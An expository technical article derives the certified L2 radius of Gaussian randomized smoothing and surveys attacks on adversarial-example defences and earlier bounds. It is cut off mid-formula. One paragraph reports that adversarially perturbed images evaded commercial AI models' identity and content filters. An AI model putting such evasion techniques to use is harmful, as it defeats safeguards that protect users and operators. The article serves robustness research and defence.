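# Gaussian randomized smoothing: the certified L2 radius and why it does not extend to large L∞ radii in high dimensions

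## Adversarial perturbations, certified robustness and the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, provably stable against small changes to its input. It runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change this vote is guaranteed to withstand when the noise is Gaussian and the change is measured by its Euclidean length. They also applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call randomized smoothing the most popular technique for provable robustness. However,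 the guarantee becomes very weak for images with many pixels if one caps the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean length. In 2020 several groups proved that no other choice of noise fixes this.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest alteration that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such an alteration every time. In one set of examples, they made AlexNet, an ImageNet network, label various ordinary photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They named the altered images adversarial examples; the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Other networks with different architectures or different training data also misclassified many of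 these images.

Models are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations after more than a decade of work. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used publicly available models to alter images, then showed the images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, using basic techniques more than ten years old.

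### Measuring a perturbation

An image classifier takes a list of d numbers as input, where d is the input dimension. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 150,528. For the smaller images of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, d is 3,072. Raw values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers that the attacker adds to the input. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any value, the maximum of |δᵢ|. Both belong to the family of Lp norms, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1. Setting p = 2 gives L2, p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. If an input had only two values, the perturbations up to a given size would fill a disc under L2, a square under L∞ and a diamond under L1.

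Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255, 100 values by about 25 each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each. Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, allows a change of 8 to all 150,528 values at once.

### Defences that passed their tests

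Most early defences were empirical. Researchers modified a network or its training, ran the known attacks against it, and reported that its accuracy held up. But the accuracy may have held up more because the attacks were weak than because the network was robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how this goes wrong. The usual attack follows a gradient: it computes which tiny change to each pixel value raises the network's error fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. Of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, seven turned out to work by spoiling the gradient. Some inserted a processing step that has no useful derivative, and others randomised the input. The adversarial examples were still there, only harder to find by the standard route. So the three researchers changed the route. Where a step had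 no derivative, they ran it as normal and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. (Smoothing randomises the input too. What sets it apart from the defences that fell is the proof.)

Researchers learned from this to some extent and began to attack their own defences with methods tailored to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past thirteen more published defences whose authors had attempted such attacks. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*.

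Adversarial training, which feeds the network adversarial examples as it learns, has a better record. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims made for it. But surviving an attack is weak evidence of robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They tested a network that classifies handwritten digits on an image of an eight, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. A strong standard attack, with 200 steps from each of ten random starts, never changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that changed it to a two.

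### Exact and conservative certificates

A certified defence relies on a proof of robustness rather than on test results. For an input x and a radius r, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer at x + δ for every perturbation δ of norm less than r, including those that no existing attack would find. The certified radius R is the largest r that the method can prove for that input.

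A certified radius guarantees that the prediction is constant within that distance of the input, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that assigns every image to the same class has an infinite certified radius at every image, including those it misclassifies. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

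Exact methods either prove that no adversarial example exists within r or establish that one does. Most of them target networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The problem is NP-complete, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) notes, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites an exact verifier that could take a few hours for one input to a network of 300 hidden units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended exact verification to networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier and an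 L∞ radius of 0.1, it resolved every sample, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% and proving that the rest had none. Cohen and colleagues observe that even at that size, verification worked only on networks whose training had limited what they could express.

Conservative methods never certify an unsafe input, but they may fail to certify a safe one. Interval bound propagation, the method of Gowal and colleagues, is the simplest to follow. It starts with an interval for each pixel value, from xᵢ − r to xᵢ + r, and computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take. It then passes those intervals to the second layer and repeats the calculation through to the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the true class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the input is certified.

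Interval bounds can be loose because they ignore how the units' outputs depend on one another. Suppose two units both output the same number t, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as if they could vary separately and returns the range from −2 to 2. These overestimates can build up from layer to layer until the final ranges overlap and the method cannot certify the prediction.

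Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the slack small, and this worked well on small images. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, their verified error was 93.87% at an L∞ radius of just 1/255. About 6% of images were therefore both classified correctly and certified, compared with 0.1% for a constant answer. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), whose method also works layer by layer, calls its approach "completely infeasible" for ImageNet. A third method bounds how fast each layer's output can change and multiplies these bounds to get a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For ordinary networks, the result is far too large to be useful.

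In 2019, smoothing was the only method that certified classifiers on full-resolution ImageNet, but Lipschitz networks now do so too. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certify ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters by building them from layers that cannot stretch distances, which keeps the Lipschitz bound tight. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for L2 perturbations.

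### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing avoids the scaling problem by ignoring the layers altogether. Take any classifier f, of any architecture, and call it the base classifier. Let ε be Gaussian noise: a list of d numbers, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The number σ is the noise level. The smoothed classifier g then follows from f by a single rule:

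g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

That winning class has probability p_A, the top-class probability, and the runner-up has probability p_B. The running example is an ImageNet image with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99. On average, f assigns the winning class to 99 of every 100 noisy copies, even though the noise typically shifts each pixel value by dozens of levels out of 255. An ordinary network would not be this consistent, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images.

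A vote over large random changes can cancel a small chosen one partly because adversarial examples are rare. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. For one of their digit networks, chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel value caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 led to an error rate of 5%.

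Rarity alone would not give a proof, however. The proof uses the noisy copies of x, which form a cloud of points centred on x. The vote at x depends on how f labels that cloud, and an attacker who moves the image to x + δ only shifts the cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, and most noisy images are about as likely to come from one as from the other. A small shift therefore cannot change the label of a large share of the cloud, which an attacker must do to fool g, whereas fooling f takes only a single point in a pocket.

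How well the noise hides the shift δ depends on the L2 norm of δ relative to σ, because only the noise component along δ helps to hide it. That component has a standard deviation of σ, or 0.25 in the running example. The full noise vector has a length close to σ√d, or about 97, but nearly all of that length is in directions orthogonal to δ.

The overlap can be calculated using Φ(z), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

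The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the two clouds it equals 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ) − 1, where ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm of δ. If σ = 0.25 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.1, the distance is 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or about 0.16. The probability that the base classifier returns class A can therefore drop by at most about 0.16, from 0.99 to 0.83, so class A keeps its majority whatever the form of f and the direction of δ. This bound is crude, and a sharper comparison of the two clouds certifies a larger radius.

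### Three papers and a conjecture

Researchers had used majority votes over noisy copies of an input as a heuristic before anyone proved a guarantee for them. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, and named their method PixelDP. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics from a database. It requires that altering one record change the probabilities of the possible outputs only slightly. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so the same requirement limits how much a small change to the image can affect the classifier's output probabilities. It was the first certified defence to run at ImageNet scale.

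Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius using Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also explained that the approach is attractive in practice because robustness to random noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to adversarial perturbations. Earlier attempts to exploit this had failed. They had added noise only during training, but the guarantee requires noise at prediction time.

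Both of these radii were smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues found the exact value in 2019 and named the method randomized smoothing.

Their paper also suggests that, because Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm so well, other noise distributions might suit other Lp norms. This was a reasonable guess, since the two earlier papers had already obtained L1 guarantees from Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. L∞ was the obvious next target because seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had claims stated in that norm. The 2020 proofs showed that the guess was wrong for L∞ when inputs have as many values as a photograph.

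## Deriving the certified L2 radius

In the running example, under the total variation bound, class A could lose up to 0.16 of the vote when the image moves by an L2 distance of 0.1. That bound can certify a radius of at most about 0.33. It is loose because it covers every possible event. Cohen and colleagues considered only events that contain 99% of the noise cloud around the original image. The probability of such an event changes much less when the image moves, so the certified radius grows to 0.58.

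Their Theorem 1 covers any number of classes. Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

(From here on, ‖δ‖ without a subscript means the L2 norm.)

The other classes share a probability of at most 1 − p_A between them, so no single one can have more than that. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) gives a shorter formula:

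R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is positive whenever p_A is above one half. Cohen and colleagues use the shorter formula in their experiments. They observed that the votes that don't go to class A usually go to a single runner-up, so 1 − p_A is a reasonably tight upper bound on p_B.

The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size, a lookup table, and a randomized procedure. The dimension d does not appear in the formula, and the proof shows why.

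### The worst base classifier

The derivation starts with two classes, A and "not A". X = x + ε is a noisy copy of the original image, and Y = x + δ + ε is a noisy copy of the perturbed one. The smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on Y with probability above one half.

A large network is too complicated to compute that probability from its layers, so the proof uses only the fact that f returns A on X with probability at least p_A. Of all the base classifiers for which this is true, the worst case is the one that returns A on Y least often. If even that classifier returns A on Y more than half the time, so does f.

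To find the worst classifier, we choose a region of input space to label A. The region must hold 99% of the old cloud and as little of the new cloud as possible. Let μ_X(z) and μ_Y(z) be the probability densities of the old and new clouds at a point z. Adding a small patch around z to the region adds an amount of the old cloud proportional to μ_X(z) and an amount of the new cloud proportional to μ_Y(z). Patches with the lowest ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) add the least of the new cloud per unit of the old cloud, so we add patches in increasing order of this ratio until the region holds 99% of the old cloud.

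This is an economist's approach to the problem. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, uses similar reasoning about marginal costs and benefits to explain why the deciding quantity is the ratio of the two densities rather than, say, their difference. The result it explains is much older than neural networks.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, asked what makes one statistical test better than another. They doubted that probability theory could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, but argued that it could supply a rule of behaviour whose user would not be wrong too often in the long run. Such a user can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a true hypothesis or accepting a false one. Neyman and Pearson compared this to a court, which may convict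 an innocent man or acquit a guilty one.

A test rejects the hypothesis when the observation falls in a chosen region. Suppose the test may reject a true hypothesis at most 1% of the time. Many regions meet this limit, and the best one rejects a false hypothesis most often. When there is one specific alternative, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best region consists of the observations whose likelihood ratio (the density under the alternative divided by the density under the hypothesis) is above some threshold.

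The certified radius can be derived by treating the base classifier as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a noisy image was drawn from the Gaussian centered on the original image, and the alternative is that it was drawn from the Gaussian centered on the shifted image. Outputting A counts as accepting the null hypothesis, and outputting any other label counts as rejecting it. A base classifier with p_A = 0.99 is then a test with a 1% false-alarm rate. The attacker succeeds only if this test detects the shift at least half the time. So if the best possible test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the shift less than half the time, A keeps its majority for every base classifier with p_A = 0.99.

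Cohen and colleagues state the lemma as follows. Let S be the set of points z where μ_Y(z) ≤ t·μ_X(z), for some positive number t. If P(f(X) = A) ≥ P(X ∈ S), then P(f(Y) = A) ≥ P(Y ∈ S). In other words, if f returns A on X at least as often as X falls in S, then f returns A on Y at least as often as Y falls in S.

The proof takes a few lines. Compare S with the region that f labels A. Let E be the extra points, which f labels A although they lie outside S, and let M be the missing points, which lie inside S but which f labels something else. Then

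P(f(Y) = A) − P(Y ∈ S) = P(Y ∈ E) − P(Y ∈ M).

Every point of E is outside S, where μ_Y is more than t times μ_X, so P(Y ∈ E) ≥ t·P(X ∈ E). Every point of M is inside S, where μ_Y is at most t times μ_X, so P(Y ∈ M) ≤ t·P(X ∈ M). The difference is therefore at least

t·[P(X ∈ E) − P(X ∈ M)] = t·[P(f(X) = A) − P(X ∈ S)],

and this is not negative, by assumption. If f is itself random, each point counts towards E or M in proportion to the probability of the label, and the argument goes through unchanged.

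### The half-space

The lemma holds for any two densities. The next step is to find out what S looks like when both clouds are Gaussian with the same σ. Their densities at z are proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²/2σ²) and exp(−‖z − x − δ‖²/2σ²), with the same constant in front. Dividing the second by the first and expanding the squares makes the ‖z − x‖² terms cancel, which leaves

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp(aδᵀz + b), with a = 1/σ² and b = −(2δᵀx + ‖δ‖²)/2σ².

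Here δᵀz is the inner product δ₁z₁ + … + δ_d z_d, which measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. Since a is positive and b does not depend on z, the ratio depends on z only through δᵀz and increases with it. The points with a low ratio therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This means the worst base classifier is linear, even though a neural network can produce more complicated decision boundaries.

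Only one coordinate now matters. Let u be the distance of a point from x in the direction of δ, so that u = δᵀ(z − x)/‖δ‖. In the old cloud, u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For S to hold exactly a share p_A of that cloud, its boundary must lie at u = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the new cloud, u has the same standard deviation, but its mean is ‖δ‖. The share of the new cloud inside S is therefore

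P(Y ∈ S) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the lemma, f returns A on the new cloud with at least this probability. Φ is above one half exactly when its argument is positive, so class A keeps its majority whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the theorem for two classes. The radius is the distance from x to the boundary of the worst classifier, because moving the centre of the cloud onto that boundary leaves half of the cloud on each side.

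In the running example, σ = 0.25 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326, so the boundary lies 0.58 from the image and

R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58.

An attacker with that budget could change one pixel value by 148 levels out of 255, or 100 values by about 15 levels each. The calculation uses only the noise along δ, so d does not appear in the formula.

The calculation also shows why the total variation bound was loose. For a shift of 0.1, the worst classifier still returns A on Φ(2.326 − 0.4), or 97.3%, of the new cloud, while the total variation bound guarantees only 83%. The half-space that loses the full 0.16 has its boundary midway between the two centres, where both clouds are dense, and holds only 58% of the old cloud. A half-space that holds 99% of the old cloud has its boundary far out in the tail, so a small shift moves few noisy copies across it.

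### More than two classes

With 1,000 classes, A can be the most probable class without having a majority, and another class can overtake it by gaining probability as A loses it. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on A's probability and an upper bound on the probability of each other class. The half-space S already gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from the same lemma with the inequalities reversed, applied to the points with a high likelihood ratio.

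Take any other class B. Let T be the half-space on the far side, in the direction of δ, that holds exactly a share p_B of the old cloud. Its boundary lies at u = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B). Moving the cloud by δ pushes it towards T, and the share inside T rises to

P(Y ∈ T) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

By the reversed lemma, f returns B on the new cloud with at most this probability. Class A is sure to stay ahead as long as its floor is above B's ceiling:

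Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius in Theorem 1. The factor of one half appears because the shift enters the inequality twice, lowering the bound on A's probability and raising the bound on B's. The same argument covers every class other than A, since p_B bounds the probability of each.

The radius is also the distance from the image to the midpoint between the two boundaries. Suppose that in the running example the runner-up, B, has a probability of only 0.001, and other classes share the rest of the 1% that does not go to A. The boundary for A is still 0.58 from the image, the boundary for B is 0.77 away, and the certified radius is 0.68. A cloud centred at the midpoint would have equal probability in the two half-spaces. If B takes the whole 1%, the boundaries coincide and the radius is again 0.58.

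The full formula can also certify an image on which no class has a majority. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, it gives a radius of 0.07, whereas the shorter formula gives no certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, that p_A and p_B alone cannot support any larger radius.

### How the radius depends on p_A and σ

The shorter formula gives these radii:

| p_A | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
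|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 3.72 |

As p_A approaches 1, each tenfold cut in the share of votes for other classes adds less to the radius. At σ = 0.25, cutting that share from 10% to 1% adds 0.26, the next tenfold cut adds 0.19, and the one after that adds 0.16. The radius has no upper limit in principle, but a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of input space, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere.

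Each row of the table holds p_A fixed, so the radius doubles each time σ doubles. For a given image, however, p_A falls as σ grows, because more noise hides more of the picture and f recognises fewer of the noisy copies. The radius stays about the same if p_A drops from 0.99 at σ = 0.25 to 0.88 at σ = 0.5 and 0.72 at σ = 1.0. For a linear two-class f, the drop in p_A exactly cancels the increase in σ, so R equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary at every noise level.

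In neural networks, the effect appears as lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet base classifier for each noise level, using images with that much noise, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

Dividing the guarantee by σ puts the size of the attack on one side and the classifier's vote on the other. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) write the two-class condition as ‖δ‖/σ ≤ |Φ⁻¹(p)|, where p is the winning class's share of the vote. The left side measures the distance between the two noise distributions, and the right side measures how decisively the class wins. They view every smoothing guarantee as having this structure, in which the distance between the distributions must not exceed a limit set by the margin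 of the vote. They used it to protect against an attacker who changes labels in the training set, and added the random noise to those labels instead of to an image.

For Gaussian clouds the left side equals √(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Rosenfeld and colleagues also quote a generic guarantee from earlier work that holds for any pair of noise distributions: the winner keeps its majority if KL ≤ −½ log(4p(1 − p)). In the running example this certifies a radius of 0.45, which is better than the 0.33 from total variation but well short of 0.58. Both generic bounds reduce the relation between the clouds to a single number, while the Neyman–Pearson argument keeps the likelihood ratio at every point. For Gaussians this extra detail adds no difficulty because the ratio has a simple form.

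### A second proof, from the slope of the score

Soon after Cohen and colleagues released their result, two groups independently proved a more general one. Let h be any function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and let s(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the Gaussian noise. If h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, then s(x) is the probability p_A at x. The general result is that

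|Φ⁻¹(s(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(s(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

Φ⁻¹(s) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, so moving the input by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(s) by at most r/σ. The constant depends only on the noise level σ, so at σ = 0.25 it is 4 for any network.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, a paper mainly about training, prove this by bounding a slope. Take σ = 1 to begin with. The score s(x) is an integral of h(t) multiplied by the Gaussian density centred on x. The input x enters only through the density, which is smooth, so s has a slope everywhere even if h jumps between 0 and 1. Differentiating the density gives the slope of s in a direction u of unit length:

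slope = E[h(x + ε)·uᵀε],

where E stands for the average over the noise.

If the average of h is p, the slope is largest when h is 1 on the noisy copies with the largest uᵀε and 0 on the rest, because those copies contribute most to the slope. Any other h with average p could be made steeper by moving some of its weight from copies with a smaller uᵀε to copies with a larger one, which keeps the average at p. So the steepest h is again 1 on a half-space, the set where uᵀε ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p), and 0 elsewhere. Integrating over this half-space gives a slope of φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.

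By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(s) is the slope of s divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(s)). The slope of s is never larger than φ(Φ⁻¹(s)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(s) is at most 1. For a general σ, distances scale by 1/σ, so the bound becomes 1/σ. Integrating the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the inequality.

Theorem 1 follows in two steps. First, on the Φ⁻¹ scale, a perturbation δ can lower class A's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise class B's by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Second, B's probability can reach A's only if these two changes add up to at least the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which requires ‖δ‖ to be at least R.

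The change of scale is essential. Salman and colleagues first show that s, without Φ⁻¹, is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π), about 0.80, at σ = 1. That bound certifies at most 0.63σ even if class A gets every vote, and 0.15 in the running example. This constant is twice as large as necessary, because the steepest possible slope is φ(0), about 0.40. Halving it doubles the radius to 0.31, still about half the true radius. A constant slope limit allows s to fall as fast near 0.99 as near 0.5, but a score near 0.99 can change only slowly. Φ⁻¹ corrects for this by stretching the top and bottom of the scale by exactly the right amount.

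*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives the same inequality without calculus. It replaces the score h(z) with a random value that is 1 with probability h(z) and 0 otherwise, which leaves the average over the noise unchanged. The half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues covers random functions of this kind, so it gives both a lower and an upper bound on s at the shifted point.

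### What the Lipschitz form adds

Theorem 1 certifies that the winning class stays the same within R. The Lipschitz form also bounds the score at every point, including those outside R. In the running example, the probability of class A is at least 0.91 at any image within 0.25 of the original and at least 0.63 within 0.5. At a distance of 0.75, well outside the certified radius, it is still at least 0.25. The same bound shows that an attacker must move the image by at least 0.26 to push class A below 90% of the vote.

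(The first proof contains these numbers too, since P(Y ∈ S) is the same floor. Theorem 1 keeps only the point at which the floor and the ceiling meet.)

The general form also applies to scores other than class probabilities. Levine and colleagues used it for saliency maps, which score each pixel value by how much it influences a network's output. An attacker can distort the map without changing the predicted class, which matters if a doctor uses the map to locate signs of disease. If two smoothed scores are s₁ and s₂, no perturbation of norm up to ρ can reverse their order as long as Φ(Φ⁻¹(s₁) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ s₂. On ImageNet, this guarantee was useless for ordinary saliency scores, so Levine and colleagues set the highest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. They could then certify that a substantial share of the most important pixels would still rank among the most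 important after an attack.

The bound also applies to confidence scores. A vote counts a noisy copy that the network assigns to class A with 51% confidence the same as one it assigns with 99% confidence. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, instead average the confidence and bound how far that average can fall. Their simplest bound is the one above, with the average confidence in place of p_A.

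The paper then improves this bound by using the distribution of the confidence scores as well as their average. For example, if a network returns a confidence of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy, the simple bound at σ = 0.25 guarantees that the average stays above one half only within a radius of 0.03. That bound has to allow for a network that returns 1 on 55% of the noise distribution and 0 on the rest, which the observed scores rule out. If the confidence is 0.55 almost everywhere under the noise distribution, it is also 0.55 almost everywhere under any shifted copy of that distribution, so the average stays at 0.55 and the radius is infinite.

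For less extreme cases, Kumar and colleagues choose a series of confidence levels and find the probability that the score exceeds each one. "The score exceeds 0.7" is a yes-or-no property of a noisy copy, just like "f returns A", so the half-space bound applies to it. Adding up the bounds for all the levels gives a lower bound on the average score. The worst case is now a score that decreases in steps along the direction of the perturbation. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method certified significantly larger radii for the confidence score than the simple bound did.

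## What tightness means and what the certificate cannot see

The larger radii that Kumar and colleagues found for confidence scores depend on measuring more than the class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ > R, there is a base classifier that has these class probabilities at x but whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ.

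The proof builds this classifier from the two half-spaces in the proof of Theorem 1. Let u again be the distance from x in the direction of δ. The classifier returns A where u is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and B where u is above σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B). These regions do not overlap, because p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Any strip between them is divided among the remaining classes in proportion to their probabilities at x. The classifier therefore matches every class probability at x. At x + δ, its probability for A is exactly that proof's floor, and its probability for B is exactly the ceiling. The two are equal at ‖δ‖ = R, and beyond that B has the higher probability.

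In the running example, suppose B gets all of the remaining 1%, and the attacker moves the image by 0.6, just over the certified radius of 0.58. The classifier in the proof returns A on 99% of noisy copies of the original image but on only 47% of noisy copies of the perturbed one.

The construction also shows that knowing the probabilities of the other 998 ImageNet classes would not enlarge the certified radius. Whatever those probabilities are, the classes fit into the strip, and B still overtakes A at the same distance.

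The boundaries can face in any direction, so the argument applies to every perturbation longer than R. The set of perturbations that can be certified from p_A and p_B is therefore exactly the L2 ball of radius R. A certificate that also covered even one perturbation outside this ball would be false for some base classifier. The set is a ball because the Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so a flat boundary at a given distance from x cuts off the same share of the probability whichever way it faces.

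### The two earlier guarantees

The guarantees before Theorem 1 use the same p_A and p_B and apply to the same smoothed classifier, but they certify smaller radii because they compare the two noise distributions with looser inequalities.

Lecuyer and colleagues took their inequality from differential privacy. (Its two parameters are usually called ε and δ, but β and γ avoid a clash here.) A randomized procedure is (β, γ)-private if, for any two neighbouring databases and any set of outputs, the probability of that set under one database is at most e^β times its probability under the other, plus γ. Here the neighbouring databases are the original image and the perturbed one. Let Y again be a noisy copy of the perturbed image. Privacy then gives two inequalities:

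p_A ≤ e^β·P(f(Y) = A) + γ

P(f(Y) = B) ≤ e^β·p_B + γ

The first sets a floor under A's new probability, and the second sets a ceiling on B's. The floor is above the ceiling if

p_A > e^(2β)·p_B + (1 + e^β)·γ.

It remains to relate β and γ to the noise. A standard result says that Gaussian noise provides this level of privacy if σ = ‖δ‖·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β and β is at most 1. Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the best β gives

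R = max over β of σβ / √(2 ln[1.25(1 + e^β)/(p_A − e^(2β)·p_B)]).

For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best choice is β = 1 with γ at about 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.55σ. A γ that large would make a privacy guarantee far too weak to protect anyone's data, but here it is only slack in an inequality. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that γ adds no chance of failure to the certificate. The cap on β limits the certificate more, because it keeps the radius from exceeding 0.57σ even when p_A = 1 and p_B = 0.

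This loss comes from the standard formula PixelDP uses for the noise, not from differential privacy itself. Rose and Oprea give the exact value of γ for Gaussian noise at every β, under the name of hockey-stick divergence, and note that these divergences characterise the tight certificates. For example, with a shift of 2.326σ and β = 2.71, e^β is about 15 and the exact γ is 0.35. Labels other than A had a probability of 0.01 before the shift, so after it they have at most 15 × 0.01 + 0.35, or 0.50. With the exact γ, PixelDP's approach therefore reaches the radius in Theorem 1.

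Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence instead. For two distributions P and Q over the classes, with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, it is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1))·log Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ)^α,

where the order α is a number above 1 that the user can choose. Their argument has three steps:

1. They find the smallest divergence that could change the winner. The cheapest way to overtake class A is to bring the top two classes level, so they compute the divergence between the original class probabilities and the nearest distribution in which those classes tie.
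2. They compute the divergence between the two noise clouds, which for Gaussians is α‖δ‖²/2σ².
3. They use the fact that running both clouds through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence between them. If the clouds are closer than the smallest divergence from the first step, the winner cannot change.

The resulting radius is

R = max over α > 1 of σ·√(−(2/α)·log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)),

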